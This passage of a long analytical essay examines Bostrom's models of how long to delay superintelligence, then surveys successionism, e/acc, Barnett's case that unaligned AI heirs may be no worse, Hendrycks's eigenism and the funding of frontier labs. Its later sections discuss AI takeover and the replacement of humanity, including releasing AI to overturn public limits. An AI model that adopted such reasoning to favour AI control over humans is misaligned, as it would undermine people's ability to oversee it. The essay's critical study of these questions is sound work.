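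Several readers took the 97 per cent to be a level of risk Bostrom would accept. He replied that calling it "acceptable" would be highly misleading, since the model shows only that life expectancy goes up. He had included it because some opponents of AI claimed or implied the opposite.

### How long should people wait?

The choice between now and never leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to launch later, when AI is safer. In Bostrom's second model, people die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before the launch and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful one. Safety work reduces the risk of the launch at a constant rate r. Another year of waiting makes the launch safer for those who survive, but some people die during the year and miss it. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens as soon as:

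risk of the launch ≤ (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

With 40 years of life left on average, m₀ is 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. This is 25 times the background risk of 0.1 per cent, so the best wait is much shorter. In the illustration of Binder's model, where AI starts with a 10 per cent risk that falls by a twentieth each year, the best wait for humanity was 33 years. In Bostrom's model, with the same rate of safety progress, people alive today should launch at once if the risk is below 32 per cent.

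An annual death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high for this purpose, though. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people now alive are young enough to survive the next few decades. If the launch carries a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's best wait is eight months. Using the actual death rate instead, at about 0.9 per cent a year to allow for today's population growing older, gives a wait of about ten years.

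### Discounting, quality and caution

Bostrom then adds complications to the model one at a time. The table gives the best wait in four sample cases, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once | 14 years |
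| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11 years | 29 years | 76 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once | 27 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 32 years |

Discounting favours waiting at first, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they lose nearly all their value. At an annual rate of 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year of life today. Discounting therefore reduces what people stand to gain from a successful launch, but only slightly reduces what they stand to lose from a failed one.

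If life after the launch is much better, discounting can instead favour launching earlier, since impatient people want the better life sooner. But with a 3 per cent discount rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, it is never best to launch at a risk above 34 per cent, however good life would be afterwards, because waiting improves people's chance of reaching it.

The last row allows for the fact that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them on the spot. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which twice as much life is only about 1.7 times as good. That makes people more cautious, but not by much. When the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its level each year, they wait 4.4 years and then launch with a 48 per cent chance of killing everyone. This result is hard to interpret because economists estimated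 the curve for lives of ordinary length, and it may be a poor guide to how much anyone values their thousandth year.

The death rate matters less in these richer models because discounting adds a second reason to hurry. But in the first column, with discounting and a doubled quality of life, using the actual death rate still changes the result from an immediate launch to a wait of about two years.

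### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, people could switch on AGI today and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a longer model with two stages: the years before AGI exists, and a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely.

He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing at it from weaker ones, and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, risk falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years and 25 per cent a year for the next year. It then falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year from then on. Risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 16 months. At the 5 per cent rate, it falls by less than a quarter of what remains over the next five years.

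This is why so many of the best pauses he finds last exactly 1.3 years. Suppose AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. The best pause after building it is about nine months if the risk today is 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent and five years if it is 95 per cent.

Bostrom also models the case where people can choose how quickly to reach AGI. In the same scenario with a 20 per cent risk, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, which he assumes is possible for the sake of the calculation, and then pause for 1.3 years. Superintelligence then arrives 3.7 years earlier than it would have without interference. At a risk of 80 per cent or more, it is better to take the full five years to reach AGI and then pause as well. Bostrom summarises the overall finding as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI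 and be ready to slow down just before they deploy it.

The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, for which there is no direct evidence because nobody has built the system in question. Gan's model gives some reason to doubt the burst, since a pause at the start was nearly as good in that model as a later one. The pause also has to be possible, and Bostrom writes that the leading developer is ahead by only "a small number of months", so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead before the pause ended.

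The best length for a pause changes if AI alters the death rate before anyone deploys AGI. In the five-year scenario with an 80 per cent risk, the best pause is 2.2 years. If AI-assisted weapons or a war doubled the death rate, it would fall to 1.3 years. If medicine cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, it would rise to 7.4 years, or to 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent instead of 3. A foreseeable improvement is enough to favour a longer wait. If people knew that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, Bostrom reckons that waiting 50 years for AGI would be no worse for them than waiting ten years is now.

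One commenter on Bostrom's post objected that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. This omission matters because a high enough probability would change his conclusions. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow, and that if AI short of superintelligence could speed it up, that would be another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that current methods of freezing the dead preserve them well enough for later revival, but hardly anyone signs up.

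### Letting tests decide

Fixing the date in advance means not using any information that arrives before it. In Bostrom's next model, nobody knows how dangerous AGI is when it first becomes available. He gives equal probability to seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 per cent, and assumes that developers test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk, so a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

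Even tests this weak are useful. In the five-year scenario, the best plan without tests is to pause for 1.3 years, which leaves an average risk of 20.2 per cent. With tests, developers wait 3.2 years on average and the risk falls to 17.3 per cent. The wait is about a year for the safest systems and more than five years for the most dangerous. In another scenario, tests bring the average launch forward by two years, because developers no longer hold back systems that keep passing. These results assume that whoever is in charge would stop when a system failed.

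### Who gains from hurrying?

An average over the whole population hides a conflict between old and young. Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year. Under the second model's condition, someone with ten years left to live should want an immediate launch at any risk below about 48 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until the risk falls to 13 per cent. Poor or miserable people also have less to lose and more to gain from a better world.

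Many moral views give extra weight to helping people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor tend to benefit from one. He doesn't calculate how much earlier.

The answer changes if a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life and gains little from more years. The long lives after a successful launch would then be worth far less. The young would also count as worse off than the old, since they can't be sure of reaching 70, and a failed launch would take away that chance. Bostrom accepts that the best date would be significantly later on this view, but he rejects the view. He suspects that people hold it because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of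 a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is evidence against the idea that old people place little value on staying alive, though it doesn't show whether they would want to live for centuries.

### What does a year's delay cost?

A simpler calculation avoids most of these assumptions. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have prevented those deaths, a year's delay is about as bad for people alive today as a 0.75 per cent chance of extinction. To make up for this, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction from the launch by about 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented only half of the deaths, half that reduction would be enough.

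On the total view, a year's delay to a future that lasts a billion years loses about one part in a billion of its value. The danger of some other catastrophe during the wait is a much larger cost, so the total view has two entries in the table:

| Cost of a year's delay | Extra safety needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Deaths of people alive today | 0.75 percentage points |
| Other existential risks, at 0.1% a year | 0.1 percentage points |
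| One year of a billion-year future | 0.0000001 percentage points |

The top and bottom figures differ by a factor of several million, but the two views disagree about whether to wait only if a year of delay would make AI between 0.1 and 0.75 percentage points safer. Both favour waiting if the gain is a full point, and going ahead if it is 0.05 points. Anyone who expects a gain outside that range can therefore choose without settling whether future generations count.

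How long a delay is worthwhile for people alive today also depends on the size of the total risk. If superintelligence carries a 1 per cent risk, a delay of more than about 16 months isn't worthwhile, even if it removes the risk completely. If the risk is 10 per cent, a delay of up to about 13 years could be worthwhile, provided it removes nearly all of the risk.

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, argues in the discussion of Bostrom's post that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people, including the readers' own parents, by delaying medical progress. He rejects any moral theory in which vast numbers of potential people make everyone now alive count for almost nothing. He also admits that his case depends largely on the risk from AI being low.

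Another commenter answered that a delayed cure is a missed benefit, not a harm, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before discovering a treatment. Barnett replied that a government that forbids the research is more like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. This seems a fair reply to the scientist comparison. But whether delay counts as a harm mainly affects who is to blame for the deaths, and Barnett still needs to show that more people would die with a pause than without one. If the risk from AI is 10 per cent, launching it would cause 820 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from all causes in 13 years.

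A pause limited to frontier AI might also cost less than these figures imply, because some of the medical progress would still happen.

### What if AI makes people richer but not longer-lived?

Nearly all of these results assume that a successful launch would extend almost everyone's life. One commenter on Bostrom's post imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the treatments. They would live for 1,400 years, but average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

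A worse possibility is that people survive a launch but wish they hadn't. Another commenter feared that those who control a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The worst outcome in the models is death, so they leave this possibility out. Including it would lower the acceptable risk, perhaps by a lot, because an extremely long life would then make failure worse as well as success better.

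The economist Charles Jones approaches the subject from the other side, starting with money. As Bostrom summarises *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones imagines a planner who wants to maximise well-being and must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth. Each year of running it carries the same risk of human extinction. The planner should keep going as long as:

growth rate > yearly risk of extinction × (value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption)

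As in Aschenbrenner's model, richer people value safety more, so the right-hand side rises until it is time to stop. How soon that happens again depends on γ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. For illustration, suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year at a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. The planner would then choose the following:

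| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 98% |

When γ is 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for enormous wealth, but when γ is 2, the acceptable risk is only about 4 per cent. The risk this planner would tolerate therefore depends on a parameter that economists debate for ordinary reasons, such as deciding how to tax the rich.

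In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones had already argued that the rising value of safety can make it best to hold back economic growth or direct research towards saving lives. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* adds growth from sources other than AI, so less is lost by stopping AI development. It also lets safety improve during a pause, so the planner has something to gain by stopping.

Longer lives change the result because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. Jones found that the planner would tolerate far more risk in total if AI also reduced mortality. For example, people so rich that more money is worthless to them might still be able to double their remaining years from 40 to 80. If the extra years keep their full value, they should accept any risk of death below 50 per cent to get them. So the case for taking large risks on behalf of people alive today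 depends mostly on medical advances. Someone who expects superintelligence to make people richer but not to extend their lives much has far less reason to hurry.

### Who agreed to the operation?

The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison could refuse the operation, even if it would certainly raise life expectancy. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and sees in this "a shockingly elitist mindset". He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

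He also expects most people to reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000, and to find the question absurd, though he offers no survey to support this. If he is right, the models describe a trade that hardly anyone wants, and launching on people's behalf would be extreme paternalism.

Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint, that the surgery analogy ignores what the patient wants. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still find an analysis of the options useful beforehand. He added that the processes that decide the outcome for AI will probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so people need to know which way to nudge them. These are reasons to do the analysis, but they don't establish that anyone has the right to act on it.

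Consent is also a problem for those who favour delay. Someone dying of cancer hasn't agreed to a pause that might deprive them of a cure, and a majority vote would overrule them too. But a pause leaves people facing the dangers they already face, while a failed launch kills people who might otherwise have lived for decades. Most of us think creating a new danger of that kind needs more justification than leaving an old one in place.

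Another objection is that the first model gives the same score to a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and to one that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people but gives the rest 1,400 years. A commenter argued that anyone would find the second launch monstrous, and that the first is worse still because it will probably leave no survivors to carry on. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the numbers matched. He also noted that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both points are reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they rely on moral considerations that the models leave out.

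### Do people alive today care about the future?

Leaving future generations out of the calculation is different from assuming that nobody alive today cares about them. Häggström says that he does care, and that his preference is therefore left out of an analysis that supposedly serves existing people. He also thinks the focus on present people lets Bostrom disown the conclusions as merely the output of a calculation.

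The complaint has some basis. The paper concludes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and the PDF calls it "clear" that superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy. In the forum version, Bostrom calls this only "plausible". He also told critics on the forum that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics. He treats it as one part of a more complicated view and thinks it is worth finding out what each part implies.

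Bostrom discusses people's concern for their families but thinks it roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This argument covers only relatives who already exist. It doesn't address the wish that humanity should continue, which Bostrom said belonged in the separate analysis of existential risk.

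People disagree about how strong that wish is. One commenter suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Surely most would call it a catastrophe, even though on a narrow person-affecting view nothing terrible has happened to anyone. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates and to research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked about human extinction in the plainest terms did not find it uniquely bad. Bostrom thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. He is surely right, but a government could give future people much less weight than present ones and still care a great deal about extinction.

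Even modest concern for future generations would change the results. One reader reprogrammed Bostrom's second model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for them. If a 20 per cent risk falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. The people who wait could still expect to live another 1,008 years.

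## Would it matter if AI systems, not humans, inherited the future?

Someone who would call universal infertility a catastrophe probably wants humans in particular to carry on. The total view, however, adds up well-being regardless of who has it, so if AI systems can have good lives and vastly outnumber us, a future without humans could score higher than one with them. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, compares a billion humans living joyful lives with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. There are 100,000 AIs for each human, so the AI world has more total well-being if each AI has more than 1/100,000 of a human's well-being.

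Some effective altruists define the future they want to protect in a way that doesn't require humans. In a debate on their online forum about extinction and the value of the future, a note in the *Discussion Thread* defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, on the grounds that most of the expected value probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish.

It takes four premises to get from there to the conclusion that AI could replace humanity without much loss:

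1. AI systems can be conscious or, on views that count satisfied preferences, can have preferences that matter morally.
2. Their lives would be good.
3. The AIs in charge would fill the future with such lives, whether on purpose or by accident.
4. We owe nothing to humanity as such, or to people alive now, that outweighs the gain.

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI systems to replace humanity. Its best-known defenders mostly appeal to evolution or physics rather than to these premises.

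### Succession as a stage of the universe

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), thinks succession to AI or to technologically augmented humans is inevitable. His reasons, which he gave in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, are that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings gain resources and power over time.

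Even if all this is right, it leaves open whether succession should come in 2035 or 2235. The lack of a world government also matters less than Sutton suggests. Countries agreed to ban biological weapons without one, although some broke the agreement.

Sutton welcomes succession by AI because he sees it as one of the universe's great transitions. Stars gave rise to planets, planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. Unlike parents, who can create intelligent beings without understanding how intelligence works, designers will understand it and be able to improve it. He says we can choose whether to regard these minds as our offspring or as frightening strangers.

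Patel objected that kinship isn't enough, since Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor and that most people have little say in what happens. Even if both points are true, they give no reason to expect AI to do better. Sutton did agree that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which would rule out a violent takeover.

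Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes blunter remarks from him, that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". It also reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". A Wall Street Journal essay, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, calls such views a niche position with some influential believers.

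### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, including AI, developed as fast as possible. Its name is a jab at effective altruism. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared in 2022 on the blog of Guillaume Verdon, then writing as Beff Jezos.

The argument starts from the thermodynamic claim that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture free energy and turn it into entropy. Life is good at this, and intelligence makes it better. Verdon regards capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because markets move resources to whoever can use them. The movement wants to follow this "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. It has no particular loyalty to biological life, since Verdon thinks minds will have to run on something other than biology to reach the stars.

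Verdon argues against regulation using the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. He infers that civilisation adapts best when people try many things at once, and that top-down rules suppress this variety.

None of this shows that the outcome would be good. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. Fitness in Fisher's sense is success at leaving copies, so a virus can be very fit.

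Verdon also dismisses the worry that our successors might be "zombies", intelligent but without any experiences, arguing that conscious minds would outcompete them. He gives no evidence for this. If unconscious systems needed fewer resources to run, competition would favour them instead.

### Would unaligned AIs be worse heirs?

Matthew Barnett poses a more serious challenge to longtermists because he starts from their own moral theory. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he points out that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, whereas AIs that killed everyone would probably build one of their own. Bostrom's argument that safety outweighs speed therefore doesn't automatically apply to AI. To apply it, a utilitarian needs some reason to think that the AIs' civilisation would be worse than ours.

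One possible reason to prefer that aligned AIs inherit the future is that they are more likely than unaligned AIs to be conscious, but Barnett doubts this. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may arise fairly easily. Aligned and unaligned AIs will also learn from much the same human data. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might enjoy getting them, much as a person enjoys a luxury watch.

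Another possible reason is that humans, or AIs that share our values, would be keener to create happy beings than other AIs would be. Barnett finds this more plausible but still weak, because few people are total utilitarians. Humans breed animals mostly to eat them, and would rather keep nature wild than replace it with data centres running happy AIs. He expects most resources to go on ordinary consumption, whether by humans or AIs, with consciousness arising as a by-product.

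He concludes that, on the total view, alignment research could be good or bad and is plausibly about neutral, and that the same is true of delaying AI to allow time for it. He supports the research anyway because it would protect people now alive, whose deaths are his main reason for thinking extinction would be terrible. But he thinks delay is clearly good only from the perspective of those who value the human species for its own sake, a view he rejects as speciesist. For everyone else, he argues, the lost medical progress counts heavily against delay.

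A commenter on his post objected that nearly all the value in a good future will come from people who set out to create it, because computers designed to run wonderful lives could hold far more well-being than computers designed to make goods. A minority of people with this aim might be enough. If 90 per cent of wealth went on status symbols such as land on Earth and the prettiest stars, they could use the other 10 per cent to buy most of the computing power cheaply.

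Suppose that resources used deliberately in this way produce 1,000 times as much well-being as resources used for consumption. If humans devote 10 per cent of their resources to this use and AIs devote 1 per cent, the AIs' future is worth about 11 per cent as much as ours. If AIs devote 20 per cent, their future is worth about twice as much as ours. Barnett replied that AIs might be more utilitarian than people. The comparison depends almost entirely on these two shares, and nobody has good evidence about either.

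Some people oppose an AI takeover for reasons that involve neither utilitarianism nor loyalty to a species. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, Yudkowsky values the kind of complexity that humans create and doesn't insist that biological humans survive to create it. He objects to AI takeover because he expects most possible AIs to leave a universe with far less of that complexity. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes, thinks that people who trust our "AI descendants" are picturing children, when they could just as well picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space.

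### Hendrycks's warning about utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks it is dangerous for people who build AI to reason this way. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, he argues that utilitarians at AI companies pose a greater threat than accelerationists because they have more influence and their theory sounds kind.

He imagines the public voting to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians might see the result as a permanent loss of well-being for future AIs, and release AI systems able to overturn the decision. They could do this without wanting human extinction, if they thought the risk was worth taking.

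The article's evidence that such people are common is weak. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because it would be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and they cover the whole profession, not the leaders of AI companies. The article's evidence about the leaders is mostly friendships and marriages that connect Anthropic to effective altruism. But many effective altruists aren't total utilitarians, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

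He has better evidence that some utilitarians would consider giving AI control. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, has proposed handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson of Forethought has written that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover, though, as the article notes, he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not a democracy.

Carl Shulman and Bostrom have proposed a compromise for a world that contains "super-beneficiaries", AIs that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. These AIs would get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium, but 0.01 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable is 2 million galaxies. A utilitarian able to choose freely could therefore spare humanity with almost no loss of total well-being.

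Hendrycks answers that nobody will have such precise control. He argues that if the only choice were between guaranteeing human survival and slightly improving the odds of a vast and happy AI civilisation, a strict total utilitarian would have to choose the AIs. He is right about what the theory implies, even if most of its adherents would be reluctant to make that choice. He proposes that the US government curb utilitarians' influence within AI companies once AI can do most of the research. That would penalise people for a moral belief they might never act on.

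Effective altruists discussed the article in a forum thread, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One participant found its portrait of the movement hard to recognise, since effective altruists worry about human extinction almost obsessively. Utilitarians might also doubt that AIs can have well-being, fear that they would suffer, or expect them to build a poor future. The same participant complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality merely because he dislikes its conclusions, as slave owners would have done. But slave owners would have objected out of self-interest, which is different from finding a conclusion monstrous on reflection, a reaction philosophers often treat as evidence.

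Another participant argued that even someone who wants a universe of blissful AIs has to solve alignment first, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal. One reply pointed out that the goal wouldn't necessarily be arbitrary, since an AI told to maximise its own well-being might succeed and wipe out humanity along the way.

Doubt about whether computers can be conscious at all is a weaker reason for caution than it seems, at least on the strict total view. By Newberry's estimates, the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁴ lives if digital minds are possible and 10⁴⁵ if they aren't. Worlds without digital minds therefore add only about a billionth as much to the expected total, unless they are far more probable. The important doubt is whether, if AIs can be conscious, the particular ones that took over would be conscious and happy.

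### Eigenism

Hendrycks proposes to replace utilitarianism with a theory he calls eigenism, from the German *eigen*, "own". It weights each being's well-being by how closely that being is connected to whoever is deciding:

value = sum of (connectedness × well-being)

This is utilitarianism if everyone's connectedness is 1, and egoism if yours is 1 and everyone else's is 0. Hendrycks measures connectedness by how much of the decision-maker's "pattern", such as memories, relationships and values, another being carries. Beings that carry the same piece of the pattern split the credit for it. When a government decides, the pattern is the whole community's.

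A hypothetical community of two people, each with a well-being of 10, shows how this blocks replacement. A quarter of the community's pattern exists only in the first person, a quarter exists only in the second, and both carry the remaining half, such as language and general knowledge. Each person's connectedness is 0.5, so the total value is 10.

If we now add 98 AIs that carry only the common half and have a well-being of 1 each, a hundred beings split the credit for that half, so each person's connectedness falls to 0.255 and each AI's is 0.005. The total drops to about 5.6, whereas on the total view, value would rise from 20 to 118. Removing the two people would leave a value of 0.5, however many AIs there were.

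Under the formula, AIs can't outweigh humans through numbers alone, but they can if their well-being is high enough. If each AI in the example had a well-being above 20, replacing both people would count as an improvement. Hendrycks thinks a stable value system would give no weight to such generic overlap, but AIs that had learned a community's history and customs might have much more in common with it.

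Before the AI Frontiers article came out, Adelstein attacked the theory in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. He shows that following it can mean creating misery. If the two people in the example had a well-being of −10 and the 98 AIs had −1, adding the AIs would raise the total from −10 to about −5.6. Splitting credit between copies also means torturing a million extra copies of somebody is hardly worse than torturing the original. By the paper's rough weights, you matter to yourself about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger. A participant in the forum thread worked out that the family dog gets about three-quarters as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined.

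Hendrycks offers the weights only as illustrations, but the objection about misery doesn't depend on them, and it seems to defeat the formula as it stands. We can still accept his point about public office. He imagines a mayor of Chicago who sells the city's parks to pay for a supercomputer that could feel immense bliss. Most of us would call that a betrayal, because the mayor owes something to Chicagoans in particular. The same reasoning counts against the premise that we owe nothing special to humanity.

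### When does this favour speed?

Binder's model treats an AI catastrophe as the loss of everything. Suppose instead that a future run by unaligned AIs would be worth a fraction a of one that goes well for humans. Suppose also that either kind of launch ends the background risk, and that a background catastrophe would leave neither humans nor AIs. Another year of waiting is then worthwhile if:

yearly fall in takeover risk × (1 − a) > background risk × [1 − takeover risk × (1 − a)]

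With a takeover risk of 10 per cent and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting has to make AI safer by the following amounts:

| Value of the AI-run future compared with the human one | Yearly fall in takeover risk needed |
|---|---|
| As bad as the human one is good | 0.04 percentage points |
| Worthless | 0.09 points |
| Half as good | 0.19 points |
| 90 per cent as good | 0.99 points |
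| Equally good or better | No fall is enough |

In the illustration of Binder's model, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by half a percentage point. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the AI-run future would be less than about 80 per cent as good as ours; otherwise it is better to launch at once. If the two futures are equally good, alignment makes no difference, but delay still exposes civilisation to plagues and wars, so the total view favours speed. Delay would be about neutral on that view, as Barnett claims, only if this background risk were also negligible. If the AIs' future would be better than ours, a strict total utilitarian should want less effort to prevent a takeover.

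Other moral views give different answers. People who give moral weight only to those alive today should see no value in happy AIs that exist after everyone is dead, so the question of timing is the same for them as before. People who want humanity to continue for its own sake should see little or no value in a future run by AIs, which favours waiting. Hendrycks would let AIs into society only as fast as it can absorb them, and would give them little autonomy until it has.

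The table also treats the value of the AI-run future as known, but nobody knows it. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth twice as much as the human future or nothing at all. On average the two futures are worth the same, which seems to favour speed. But if humans stayed in control until they found out, they could hand over in the good case and decline in the bad one, and the average would rise from 1 to 1.5 times the value of the human future. The commenter who answered Barnett similarly argued that people who keep control can always create AIs with better values later, whereas a takeover may be impossible to undo. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a "long reflection" for much the same reason. Once humanity is safe, it would take its time deciding what to do with the future before doing anything irreversible.

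This argument depends on people learning the answer and acting on it, even if it meant giving up power. They might well refuse. But even a 1 per cent chance that they would do both would raise the expected value by half of one per cent, enough to justify about five years of background risk.

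## Why did people who feared advanced AI help to build it?

People who want humans to keep control of the future may still build powerful AI because they expect somebody else to build it if they don't. This reasoning led some of the people most worried about AI to fund or join DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also gave effective altruism close ties to an industry that many effective altruists think could kill everyone.

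### When does a careful company make AI safer?

If powerful AI is coming regardless of what any one group does, worried people can influence only how it arrives. A careful company at the frontier can do safety research on the strongest models, which outsiders may never get to study. Its rivals may feel pressure to copy its good practices, and lawmakers may take its advice because it knows the technology. If the careful company reaches superintelligence first, its leaders will at least take the danger seriously. A reckless company might accidentally cause a catastrophe, and an authoritarian government might use superintelligence to make its rule permanent.

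Whether joining the race lowers the risk depends on how everyone else reacts. Suppose that without the careful company, superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the company joins, it has a 25 per cent chance of leading, and the risk is only 10 per cent if it does. If the rivals' risk stays at 20 per cent, the total risk is:

(25% × 10%) + (75% × 20%) = 17.5%

So joining lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. But a new competitor might make the others hurry and test their models less. If that raises the rivals' risk to about 23.3 per cent, the total is back at 20 per cent. If the rivals' risk rises any further, everyone would be safer if the careful company had never existed.

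The better the company's chance of leading, the more harm it can do to its rivals' safety before it cancels out the benefit:

| Chance that the careful company leads | Total risk if rivals stay at 20% | Rivals' risk at which joining does no good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 21.1% |
| 25% | 17.5% | 23.3% |
| 50% | 15% | 30% |

A company that accepts this reasoning therefore has a motive to get ahead and stay ahead, which is likely to make its rivals hurry even more.

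The company could also make its rivals safer. If they copied enough of its practices to cut their own risk to 18 per cent, the total in the original example would fall to 16 per cent. Even a careful company with no chance of leading would then reduce the risk by two points.

Competition may also bring superintelligence forward for everyone. In the illustration of Binder's model, each year of preparation reduces the risk from AI by a twentieth. If that applies to every company in the example, and we ignore background risk, the careful company's benefit disappears once it has brought superintelligence forward by about two and a half years.

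This reasoning assumes that the company would be safer than its rivals. If it wouldn't be, joining them achieves nothing unless they learn something from it, and any extra competition makes matters worse. Founders are poorly placed to judge how safe their company will be, since hardly anyone starts a company expecting to run it recklessly.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, was sceptical about the danger from AI until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009. He later invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, including AI companies he hoped to steer towards safety. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he says in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023).

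One of those companies was DeepMind, founded in Britain in 2010, where Tallinn also sat on the board. LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, lists Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among DeepMind's other owners. Tallinn can't have displaced much other investment there. In a forum comment on the claim that he and Thiel funded DeepMind, he said his fund had missed the first investment round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for more than $400 million.

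Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit that would build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended granting it $30 million over three years, without taking shares. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the main aim was influence. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell and by then ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board, share responsibility for overseeing its safety work and visit about once a week.

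Open Philanthropy's reasoning was an early version of the case for working at the frontier. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also believed that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, although it had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI as broadly as possible because it thought secrecy might sometimes be safer.

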